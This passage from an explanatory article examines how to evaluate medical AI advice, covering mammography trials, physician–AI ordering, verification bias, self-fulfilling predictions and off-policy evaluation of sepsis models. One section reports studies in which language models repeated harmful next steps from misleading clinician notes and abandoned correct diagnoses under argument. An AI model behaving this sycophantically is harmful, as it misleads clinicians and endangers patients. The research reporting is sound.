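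| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end is below 1.2, so AI-supported reading passed. The interval also includes 1, so the difference between 82 and 93 cancers could easily be chance. Lund University headlined its announcement "Fewer missed cancer cases", which this comparison can't establish. The increase in sensitivity is less likely to be chance (p = 0.031).

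The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48). Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive, so they are weaker evidence than the main result. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an interim analysis of 80,033 women in which 1.5% of each group had a false positive result, so false alarms don't seem to have increased.

MASAI tested the software's marks and risk scores together, so the trial can't separate their effects. The radiologists could see the marks, so their readings weren't independent of the software. ScreenTrustCAD is closer to a test of AI as an independent reader. In that trial, one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09).

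Neither trial supports removing radiologists altogether. Jessie Gommers told The ASCO Post that the method still needs at least one radiologist to read each scan (*Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*).

#### What interval cancers can show

Some cancers that screening misses cause symptoms before the next round. MASAI followed every woman for two years to count these cases. It had assigned the women to two groups at random, so the groups' counts can be compared fairly.

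But an interval cancer isn't necessarily a reading error. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers. They saw signs of cancer in 37 (31%) and nothing in the other 82, so even a perfect reader would not have detected most of these cancers. Counting interval cancers can also underestimate reading errors, because a slow-growing cancer that a radiologist misses may cause no symptoms before the next screening finds it.

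A lower interval cancer rate also can't rule out overdiagnosis, which is finding a cancer that would never have harmed the woman and can lead to unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy. In MASAI, screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but the interval cancer rate was only 0.2 per 1,000 lower. The remaining extra cancers, about 1.2 per 1,000, are some mixture of cancers that would otherwise have been found later and cancers that would never have caused harm.

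The rise in sensitivity doesn't settle the matter, because of how the calculation works:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

For the AI group, sensitivity is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. An overdiagnosed cancer counts as found by screening, so it raises sensitivity just as a useful early diagnosis does.

The expert panel paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* says the extra cancers suggest a real benefit, because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is plausible because invasive cancers can spread, but some grow too slowly to matter in a woman's lifetime. Later screening rounds will help settle this, since they should find fewer cancers in the group screened with AI support if it mostly finds cancers early. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, also wants studies of those later rounds.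 The published results don't show whether AI support prevents deaths from breast cancer, and finding out would take many more years.

### Whether the doctor or the AI goes first

Transpara scores a mammogram without being given the radiologist's opinion, but doctors often include their own suspicions when they ask a chatbot a question. Whether the doctor or the chatbot answers first can therefore affect both answers.

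Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this with 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4 in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026). The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Twenty-seven saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The remaining 43 answered first, using ordinary resources such as PubMed and Google, then consulted the AI and could revise their answers. Other physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from.

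| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Physicians, then AI, then a revised answer | 82% |
| AI, then physicians | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point difference between the two orders could be chance, because the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points. The physicians who saw the AI's view first scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient. The 75% comes from the first answers of the 43 physicians who later consulted the AI, so they may have improved partly because they had a second try at the case. Their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's view and fell in 12.

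In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) studied how independent the doctors' final answers were. They used 82 difficult case reports about hormone disorders. An AI system called PULSE gave the right main diagnosis in 57% of them. In the serial group, five junior specialists made a diagnosis alone, then saw PULSE's answer and could revise their own. In the concurrent group, three other junior specialists and three residents (doctors still in training) had PULSE's answer from the start.

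Accuracy was similar, at 48% to 56% in the serial group and 45% to 62% in the concurrent group. But the serial doctors' final answers were right and wrong on nearly the same cases as PULSE's, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.88, compared with 0.29 to 0.60 for the specialists in the concurrent group. The published percentages imply that each serial doctor ended up right on at most three of the 35 cases PULSE got wrong. Doctors in the concurrent group were right on 3 to 14 of them.

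The study can't show that doctors should see the AI's answer from the start, because the groups consisted of different doctors, and with so few of them, individual habits could explain the gap. It suggests that answering first doesn't keep a doctor's final answer independent if she then changes it to match the AI's. In another experiment, 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds with help from an AI that became less and less reliable. Bihorac (2026) reports in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* that recording their own judgement first didn't improve the physicians' overall accuracy.

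### How the doctor's view changes the AI's

Everett and colleagues told the AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer. To check whether it did, they compared a sample of physicians' lists of three possible diagnoses with AI answers on the same cases. All three diagnoses appeared in 48% of the AI's answers when it had received the physician's list, and in only 3% when it hadn't. The sample was small, with 58 answers on two cases, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

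Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, followed this up on a larger scale in March 2026. They took 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and tested 21 versions of eight models, running each case 20 times. Each model saw the case in three ways:

- alone;
- with notes from an expert, whose list of diagnoses included the right one;
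- with misleading notes, which left out the right diagnosis and recommended some harmful next steps.

The models listed the right diagnosis more often when they had expert notes, by 20.4 percentage points on average. Some of that gain probably came from copying, since the notes contained the right diagnosis. Misleading notes lowered the rate by 5.4 points on average. The rate for GPT-4o, one of the oldest models in the study, fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly fell.

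The models also repeated harmful advice. Independent clinicians had rated the misleading next steps by how badly they could hurt the patient. On average, a model repeated 32% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of its 20 runs, but only 5% in more than half of the runs. Keeping only the advice that appeared in most runs would therefore remove much of the danger, though it would also lose some helpful steps. It would not filter out errors that a model makes nearly every time.

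In a separate test, the researchers argued with the models about their diagnoses. GPT-4o switched every time when it had chosen the wrong diagnosis and they argued for the right one, and 97% of the time when it had chosen the right diagnosis and they argued for a plausible wrong one. A doctor who persuaded GPT-4o to switch would have learned almost nothing about who was right. Versions of GPT-5 that reason at length before answering accepted only 6% to 7% of the arguments for a wrong diagnosis, but also only 26% to 28% of those for the right one.

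According to Seugling (2026), in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, a 2026 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine* argues that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add up instead of cancelling out. The results with misleading notes fit this argument, because the doctor's mistake made the AI worse, and the AI's agreement could then make the doctor more confident. But in the trial with 70 physicians, consulting the AI improved far more answers than it harmed, even though the AI had seen what the physicians thought.

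Bihorac reports that W. Michael Brode, in a review in the same journal, recommends that doctors form their own assessment before consulting AI. Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's view before telling it the clinician's, at least for models that are easily swayed. A doctor can do both by writing down her own view, giving the AI only the facts of the case, and then comparing its answer with hers. If she has already told the AI what she thinks, expressing doubt helps. Adding a statement that began "I am not confident in my reasoning" recovered most or all of the accuracy that three newer models had lost to misleading notes, but it didn't reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous advice.

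### A second read of the apixaban advice

For suggestion (b), 5 mg of apixaban twice daily, the best second reader is probably a pharmacist, who would check it against the label and correct it to 2.5 mg. Another AI system might also catch the error. But 5 mg is the usual dose, so it will have appeared most often in the training data of both systems, and they could make the same mistake. The doctor should give the second system the patient's details and ask for the dose, without mentioning the first one's answer. If the answers differ, she can find the correct dose on the label and doesn't need a third reader.

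Suggestion (a), to restart apixaban at all, is harder to check this way. Another AI system would probably draw on the same guideline and the same few trials, so a matching answer would add little. The second system could still be useful if its answer included something missing from the first, such as the results of ENRICH-AF or the need to know where in the brain she bled.

A stroke specialist can look at the scan itself and may notice signs of fragile blood vessels that the report didn't mention. The specialist might also suggest an option the AI left out, such as a procedure to close off the pouch of the heart where most of these clots form. To keep this opinion independent, the family doctor can send the scan and the patient's history but withhold the AI's recommendation until the specialist replies.

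A cardiologist might disagree with the stroke specialist without either having made an error, if one estimates a higher risk of a clot and the other a higher risk of another bleed. There is no known correct answer they could look up to settle it. The family doctor can ask each of them to estimate both risks, which would show where they differ and give the patient estimates she can weigh for herself.

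## What one patient's outcome can show

The woman's family doctor could restart the apixaban, or leave it off, and see how the patient does, but the outcome may not settle the disagreement. Waiting works well for some advice, such as taking a painkiller for a headache, because the patient will know the same evening whether it helped. The stroke that apixaban might prevent could be years away, and if the patient takes the drug and never has a stroke, nobody can tell whether the drug prevented one. By the time an outcome arrives, the company may also have replaced the AI model that gave the advice.

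### When a result settles the question

An outcome is most informative when an AI system's suggestion concerns something already present in the patient's body that a test can find whatever the doctor does next. If the system suggests that a patient's abdominal pain is appendicitis and a surgeon operates, a pathologist can examine the appendix and confirm or rule out the diagnosis within days. A urine culture shows in two or three days which bacterium is causing an infection and which antibiotics stop it growing, so doctors can use it to check both the diagnosis and the choice of drug.

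Negative results need more caution because a biopsy needle can miss a tumour, and antibiotics taken before the sample can stop bacteria growing in the culture. A confirmed diagnosis also doesn't prove that the treatment was right. For example, some patients with appendicitis recover on antibiotics without surgery.

One patient can occasionally test a treatment too. If her condition is stable and the drug acts and wears off quickly, she can switch several times between the drug and a placebo, in random order and without knowing which she is taking. This is called an n-of-1 trial, and it comes close to showing what happens to the same person with and without the drug. It suits chronic pain but can't work for strokes, because a doctor can't undo a stroke and try the other option.

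### Too few patients to see a difference

Even experience with many patients may not show a doctor which of two treatments is better. Suppose that, among patients with atrial fibrillation, 1.6% a year have a stroke on one anticoagulant and 1.3% on another (both rates are invented), and that an AI system recommends the better drug. A doctor who gave each drug to 100 similar patients for a year would expect 1.6 strokes in one group and 1.3 in the other. The group on the better drug would have fewer strokes only 44% of the time, more strokes 31% of the time, and the same number 25% of the time.

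The number of patients that a trial needs in each group is roughly:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two stroke rates. The value of z₁ is 1.96 if the researchers accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists. The value of z₂ is 0.84 if they want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. So:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.016 × 0.984 + 0.013 × 0.987] ÷ 0.003² ≈ 24,900

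To detect the difference, a trial would need about 25,000 patients on each drug for one year, far more than any doctor treats. The difference still matters because it amounts to 3,000 strokes a year among a million patients.

Large effects are much easier to see. If a treatment cut deaths from 50% to 10%, the same formula gives about 17 patients per group. Doctors can therefore learn from their own experience that advice is disastrous or remarkably good, but most treatment choices are between options whose results differ much less.

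### Patients whose doctors overrode the advice

A hospital has more patients than one doctor, and it could compare those whose doctors followed the AI's advice with those whose doctors overrode it. In this invented example, 5% of mild cases and 30% of severe cases die whatever the doctor does:

| | Advice followed | Advice overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 900, of whom 45 die | 300, of whom 15 die |
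| Severe cases | 100, of whom 30 die | 700, of whom 210 die |
| All cases | 1,000, of whom 75 die (7.5%) | 1,000, of whom 225 die (22.5%) |

Following the advice has no effect on deaths. It seems to cut them by two-thirds only because doctors overrode the advice more often when the patient was severely ill. This is called confounding by indication, and it could also make good advice look harmful if doctors used the AI mainly for their sickest patients. A doctor's impression that her patients do well when she follows the AI could be misleading for the same reason.

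Comparing mild cases with mild and severe with severe removes the illusion here because the table records severity, but patient records often don't. For example, a doctor may override the advice because the patient looks grey and frightened, and never write that down. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to learn treatment advice from patient records. It points out that no test of the data can show whether such hidden reasons remain, and that adding data from more patients doesn't remove the bias.

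### Patients nobody tests

Diagnoses have a definite right answer, but doctors usually look for it only in some patients. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. An AI system flags 80 of them, along with 70 healthy people. The hospital tests everyone the AI flagged and a random 10% of the rest:

| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, all tested | 80 | 70 |
| Not flagged, tested | 2 | 83 |
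| Not flagged, not tested | 18 | 747 |

The AI found 80 of the 100 ill patients, so its true sensitivity is 80%. But the hospital knows of only 82 ill patients, so it calculates a sensitivity of 98% (80 ÷ 82). Its estimate of specificity is too low. The AI correctly cleared 830 of the 900 healthy people (92%), but only 83 of the 153 healthy people who were tested (54%).

This distortion is called verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a simulation study, gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer, where doctors recommend a biopsy only to men with a high PSA. The bias was once common in research. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review by Reid, Lachs and Feinstein that found the bias in 54% of 112 studies.

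Begg and Greenes devised a correction. As *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains, it uses the proportion of tested patients who are ill to estimate how many of the untested are. In the example, 2 of the 85 tested patients without a flag were ill, and 850 patients had no flag:

estimated ill patients without a flag = 850 × 2/85 = 20

corrected sensitivity = 80 ÷ (80 + 20) = 80%

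The correction assumes that, among patients with the same AI result, the tested and the untested are equally likely to be ill. Random selection makes that true on average, but doctors don't choose patients at random. If they tested the 85 patients who looked most unwell, they might find 10 of the 20 missed cases. The formula would then give 100 missed cases and a sensitivity of 44%. The uncorrected figure, 80 ÷ 90 or 89%, would be closer to the true sensitivity of 80%.

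Even with random selection, small numbers make the corrected figure unreliable, because it depends on finding two ill patients among the 85. About 12% of the time, the sample would contain none, and the AI would appear to miss nothing. If the sample contained four, the estimate would fall to 67%. The simulation study found such corrections inadequate when there are few missed cases to count, which is usual with a good test.

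Doctors sometimes check negative results with a weaker test instead of the reference test. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans. Only 57 of them had the reference test, an X-ray of the lung arteries with injected dye. For the other 74, the researchers relied on whether any sign of a clot appeared later. A patient whose small clot dissolved without symptoms would have counted as a correct negative.

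### Predictions that change the outcome

A correct warning can look false if doctors act on it, as in the earlier sepsis example. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025), Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues describe a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure, which doctors then prevent with fluids and hydrocortisone.

Suppose the model correctly predicts a 30% risk of low blood pressure for each of 100 patients, and treatment halves that risk. Only 15 of them get low blood pressure, so an auditor would conclude that the model's estimate is twice the true risk. If the developer retrains the model on these patients, it will predict a 15% risk for similar patients. Doctors who treat only patients with a predicted risk above 20% will then leave them untreated, and 30 in 100 will get low blood pressure.

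Lenert, Matheny and Walsh described the problem in the 2019 paper *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*. Perdomo and colleagues then developed a general theory of it in *Performative Prediction*, and Liley and colleagues analysed the effects of retraining in a 2021 paper. Balcarcel and colleagues worry that clinicians will lose trust in a useful model and abandon it. They suggest measuring how consistently clinicians act on the model's advice, because a run of apparent false alarms may reflect successful treatment if doctors treated every patient.

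#### When doctors withhold treatment

A prediction can also make itself come true by changing who gets treated. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. A model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and the hospital treats only the patients predicted to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds radiotherapy from the patients who would have benefited.

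Here are invented survival rates for that case, with equal numbers of patients in the two groups:

| | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, everyone treated | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| After, only slow-growing tumours treated | 60% | 20% | 0.71 |

AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a model separates patients. Here it is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The model's AUC rose because 20 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours died.

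van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when a higher AUC is a bad sign. Their results apply to a simple case in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature, and doctors had previously treated either everyone or no one:

| Who gets treatment under the model | Before the model | A higher AUC means |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone treated | Harm |
| Patients with a good prognosis | No one treated | Benefit |
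| Patients at high risk | Everyone treated | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk | No one treated | Harm |

A lower AUC means the opposite in each row. They also proved a result about calibration, the match between predicted and observed risks. If a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it to choose treatments, it made no useful difference. Either the doctors treated the same patients as before, or the treatments they changed had no effect. Real hospitals are more complicated than this, but even if a risk score stays perfectly accurate after launch, that doesn't prove it helps patients.

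A correct warning can also be useless because the clinicians already knew about the problem. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) constructs an example in which a model sees what the clinicians have done for a patient and raises an alert whenever their actions suggest concern. The model predicts the disease perfectly, but only by repeating the clinicians' suspicion, and without that information it would give every patient a 50% risk. To find out whether an alert adds anything, a hospital has to check whether the alert came before the clinicians acted.

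#### After a cardiac arrest

Self-fulfilling predictions are hardest to detect when doctors withdraw life support. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes Hans, a 62-year-old in a coma after a cardiac arrest. His tests suggest severe brain damage, so his doctors and family agree to stop treatment, and he dies. The decision may have been reasonable, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody can find out.

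In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (2025), Elmer, Coppler and colleagues tried to estimate how often this happens. They reviewed 1,431 patients from one hospital who had died after doctors limited or withdrew life support, or after their organs failed or their hearts stopped again. Three or four experts studied each case, and each estimated the chance that the patient would have woken up and left hospital alive if treatment had continued.

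| Experts' estimates | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| All below 1% | 36.2% |
| Some below 1%, some at 1% or more | 47.9% |
| All at 1% or more | 15.9% |

Still, in 86% of cases every expert put the chance below 10%, so most of these patients would probably have died anyway. The experts also knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic, and the records can't show which experts were right.

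Continuing treatment is a more direct test. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 patients in Germany who were still in a coma after three days and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome, meaning moderate disability at worst. First-week results for pupil and corneal reflexes were recorded for 29 of these 33 patients, and 5 of them had lacked normal reflexes. This is a standard sign of a poor prognosis, so a doctor relying on it alone would have been wrong about all five. No patient with two or more bad signs within 14 days had a good outcome. That is reassuring, although the study was small and left out patients whose doctors withdrew life support early.

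### How often clinicians hear what happened

Many clinicians never find out how their patients did. In *Effect of an Outcome Feedback Reporting System*, Cifra, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that emergency physicians reopened the records of 26% of the children they had sent to intensive care in the same hospital. This rose to 80% after the hospital began sending the physicians reports on outcomes. The study covered only 180 children, and other changes at the hospital could explain part of the rise. But these were some of the sickest children the physicians saw, so they probably didn't follow up milder cases more often.

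*Exploring current physicians' failure to communicate clinical feedback back to transferring physicians* found that doctors who take over a patient seldom tell the previous doctor how the case developed. In *The urgent need for patients' diagnoses and outcome feedback*, a survey of more than 400 ambulance staff in Germany, a quarter said they never hear about their patients' later treatment.

Patients also sometimes go to a different hospital when they need more care, so a doctor who sends someone home with chest pain may never learn that it was a heart attack. *Revisit rates and associated costs after an emergency department encounter* (2015) tracked emergency patients across six US states. Within three days, 8.2% of them returned to an emergency department or hospital, and 32% of those visits were to a different institution.

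The outcomes clinicians hear about aren't a representative sample. Emergency clinicians interviewed for *A Patient Outcomes–Driven Feedback Platform for Emergency Medicine Clinicians* reported hearing mostly about bad outcomes. A doctor who hears mainly about failures could come to distrust good advice. Hearing nothing can also mislead clinicians, because they often take it to mean that they were right.

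### Whether feedback improves judgement

Even prompt and accurate feedback has mixed effects. Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, randomly assigned 125 Dutch medical interns to three groups and had them all diagnose 20 chest X-rays. One group got no feedback, another learned whether each answer was right, and the third also got an explanation. On ten new X-rays, the groups scored 49%, 65% and 68%.

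The researchers also measured how well the interns' confidence matched their accuracy, which matters because a doctor who can tell when she is probably wrong knows when to get a second opinion. Feedback improved the match overall but not on difficult X-rays, though the test included too few difficult X-rays to be sure of that second result.

Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, found no benefit from feedback in an earlier experiment on harder written cases. They gave 12 cases to 69 trainee family doctors and showed half of the trainees the correct diagnosis after each case. The trainees who received feedback were less confident than the others on cases they got right (5.9 against 6.5 on a nine-point scale) and about equally confident on cases they got wrong.

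Knowing the outcome can also distort how doctors judge a decision. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (2025), van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues asked 62 supervisors of trainee doctors to grade the reasoning in written cases. In one, a trainee treated a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a clot in the lung. Half the supervisors read that the patient recovered, and the other half read that she got worse because she did have a clot. Across all the cases, the same reasoning averaged 6.26 out of 10 after a good outcome, just above the pass mark of 6, and 5.25 after a bad one.

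A doctor reviewing AI advice is likely to make the same mistake, praising the system when patients do well and blaming it when they don't. If she writes down at the time what the AI suggested, what she decided and why, and how likely she thought each outcome was, she can later judge the decision by what she knew when she made it.

### A year without a stroke

Suppose the family doctor and her patient decide to restart apixaban at the correct dose of 2.5 mg, and a year later the patient has had no stroke. Whether restarting was right depends mostly on the patient's risk of another brain haemorrhage. In the earlier invented figures, which counted all strokes equally, the drug helped patients at low risk and harmed those at high risk.

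Say the doctor had no idea which group her patient belonged to, and put the chance of low risk at 50%. To update that figure, she divides the rate of what happened in the low-risk group by the sum of the rates in both groups:

| What happens in the year on apixaban | Per 100 low-risk patients | Per 100 high-risk patients | New chance that she is low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stroke | 95 | 89 | 52% |
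| Ischaemic stroke | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Brain haemorrhage | 3 | 9 | 25% |

After a year without a stroke, the doctor's estimate of the chance that restarting was the better choice rises only from 50% to 52%. An ischaemic stroke would have taught her nothing about the risk of bleeding, even if it felt like proof that the treatment had failed. Only another haemorrhage would have changed her estimate much, and it would still have left a one-in-four chance that restarting was the better choice.

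The same applies to the dose. If the patient had taken 5 mg twice daily for a year without bleeding, it would still have been the wrong dose for her. A follow-up visit is more useful for repeating the measurements used to choose the dose. If she now weighs 61 kg and her creatinine is unchanged, she meets only one of the label's three criteria for the lower dose, and her dose should go up to 5 mg twice daily until she turns 80.

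## Measuring the effect of AI advice across many patients

Doctors can't tell from one patient's year on apixaban whether the advice to restart it was right, but the results of thousands of patients can show whether a source of advice does more good than harm on average. A randomised trial is the best way to find out, but trials are slow and could expose patients to a dangerous AI system. Researchers therefore often start with the records of patients whom doctors treated without AI, and estimate how those patients would have fared if the doctors had followed the AI's advice.

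### Estimating results from old records

Much of this work concerns sepsis. Patients with sepsis can develop dangerously low blood pressure, which doctors treat with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow blood vessels. Doctors differ widely on how much of each to give. According to *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), these choices strongly affect outcomes on average, but the disease is so complex that their effect on any one patient is "largely unknowable".

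In this research, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each treatment for a patient in a given condition. Off-policy evaluation uses patients whom doctors treated under one policy, their own, to estimate the results of another, the AI's. The usual method is weighted importance sampling, which gives each patient a weight:

weight = probability of the recorded treatment under the AI's policy ÷ its probability under the doctors' policy

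estimated result = sum of (weight × result) ÷ sum of weights

The researchers know the first probability because they built the AI. They have to estimate the second from what doctors did for similar patients.

Suppose four patients each needed one decision, between fluids alone and an early vasopressor. All the figures are invented:

| Patient | Recorded treatment | Probability under AI's policy | Probability under doctors' policy | Weight | Survived? |
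|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Vasopressor | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.0 | Yes |
| B | Fluids | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | No |
| C | Fluids | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Yes |
| D | Vasopressor | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | No |

The weights add up to 6, and the survivors' weights add up to 4, so the estimated survival under the AI's policy is 4 ÷ 6, or 67%. Two of the four patients actually survived (50%), so the AI's policy looks better.

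Patient A counts three times because doctors gave a vasopressor to only 30% of patients like her, while the AI would have given one to 90%. She also represents similar patients who did not get the drug. Patient B hardly counts, because the AI would rarely have chosen his treatment. Patient A therefore carries half the total weight, and if she had died, the estimate would have been 1 ÷ 6, or 17%.

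The plain version of the method divides by the number of patients instead of the sum of the weights. Here it would give 4 ÷ 4, or 100% survival, and with other patients it can give more than 100%, which is impossible. The weighted version avoids this problem but is somewhat biased when there are few patients.

### When the estimate fails

The method can only reweight treatments that doctors gave, so the doctors' choices have to overlap with the AI's. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) describes sepsis models that tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated most of these patients aggressively, and many had died anyway. The data included almost no very sick patients who went without treatment, so it held no evidence against the idea that such patients might do better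 untreated.

The records also have to include every factor that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Suppose patient A got her vasopressor early because an experienced doctor was on duty, but she survived because of other care that doctor gave. The calculation would attribute her survival to the vasopressor and multiply that error by three. Adding more patients wouldn't remove this confounding, but Gutman and colleagues describe a partial remedy called sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to change the recommendation.

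Overlap is much harder to get when treatment involves a series of decisions, because a patient's weight is the product of the ratios for all of them. If the AI's policy always names a single treatment, a patient's weight falls to zero as soon as the doctor chooses a different one. In the data that Gottesman and colleagues used, patients stayed in intensive care for an average of 13 four-hour intervals. If doctors had a 70% chance of matching the AI in each interval, they would match it throughout in only about 1% of stays of that length (0.7¹³).

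On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients actually had a weight above zero. These patients were also unusual, with an average stay of 3.7 intervals. Even with a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice, only 167 patients had a weight above zero.

Gottesman and colleagues also evaluated a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors. It seemed to do better than every other policy, including the doctors' own, on one weighted estimate. But that estimate used only patients whom doctors had given neither treatment, and they were less ill to begin with.

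### The AI Clinician and its critics

The best-known sepsis system of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. It used reinforcement learning, in which software searches for the series of choices that leads to the best outcome, in this case survival. The developers built it from 17,083 intensive care admissions and tested it on 79,073 others. They reported that its choices had a reliably higher estimated value than the doctors', and that patients were least likely to die when their doses matched its recommendations.

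The second result is weak evidence, although it sounds convincing. A few months earlier, Gottesman and colleagues, a group that included three of the AI Clinician's developers, had plotted death rates against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose a similar model recommended. Death rates were lowest where the gap was zero, but the pattern looked much the same for a policy that chose treatments at random and for one that never treated anyone. Most of the recommended doses were small, so a large gap usually meant that the patient had received a large dose, and sicker patients get larger doses and die more often.

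The same researchers found that arbitrary choices in building a model can change its advice. They sorted patients into 100 groups and trained a model on them, then repeated the process with different random starting points. The new models' treatment recommendations matched the first model's only 26% of the time.

In 2019, Jeter and colleagues challenged the AI Clinician's other result, its higher estimated value. They showed that a policy of giving no drugs usually outscored the doctors too. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They agreed that the method favours a no-drug policy by keeping only the healthiest patients, but argued that this couldn't explain their own result, because the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor than doctors had given. They had also limited it to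 treatments that doctors chose fairly often. In 513 of its 750 categories of patient condition, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment.

That is a fair defence against the charge that the system had merely picked out healthy patients. But it leaves 237 categories in which 5% or fewer of patients had received the recommended treatment, so over a series of decisions very few patients were treated as the AI recommended throughout. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that off-policy evaluation is very difficult, and wrote that the system was nowhere near ready for use as a medical device.

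### A sepsis model from 2026

Researchers still use weighted importance sampling. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a simpler model than the AI Clinician. For each patient, the model finds 100 similar cases, groups them by treatment and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. There are 12 treatments, so each death rate is based on an average of about eight cases.

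The researchers gave treatments other than the recommended one a small probability, so that a single mismatch didn't reduce a patient's weight to zero and remove them from the calculation. They also capped the largest weights. Each patient's score was 15 points for leaving hospital alive or −15 for dying, with small adjustments for changes in organ function, and later results counted for less.

In 6,928 patients whose records the AI had not trained on, its policy scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors' (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61). The interval excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and bias is a more serious worry. Survival and death are 30 points apart, so if the whole difference came from deaths, without discounting, the AI's policy would save about ten lives per 100 patients. That would be an extraordinary benefit from adjusting fluids and vasopressors. Some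 of the difference could come from confounding, and some from timing, because survival scores higher when patients are discharged sooner.

A sample screen from the study shows how confounding might arise. It recommends stopping fluids and weaning the patient off all vasopressors, because similar patients who got this treatment had the lowest death rate. But doctors wean patients who are already recovering, which could explain the low death rate. The model compares patients with similar severity scores, which should reduce this bias but may not remove it.

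The researchers also looked at four overlapping groups of difficult cases:

| Patients | Number | AI's score minus doctors' score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,928 | 2.97 | 1.22 to 4.61 |
| Plausible treatments differ widely | 2,767 | −1.43 | −4.21 to 1.83 |
| Abnormal results in at least five body systems | 1,465 | −2.98 | −6.24 to 1.38 |
| Many plausible treatments | 1,104 | −1.70 | −4.97 to 3.72 |
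| High severity score | 1,819 | 2.37 | −1.28 to 5.37 |

The AI's policy scored below the doctors' in three of the four groups. But all four intervals include zero, so the data don't show whether the AI was better or worse than the doctors for these patients.

In a separate comparison, the AI's advantage was 4.83 points smaller (1.29 to 8.11) in patients whose plausible treatments differed widely than in everyone else. It was also 6.00 points smaller (1.42 to 9.73) in patients with widespread abnormal results. So the overall score of 2.97 is a poor guide to the cases in which a doctor is most likely to want advice.

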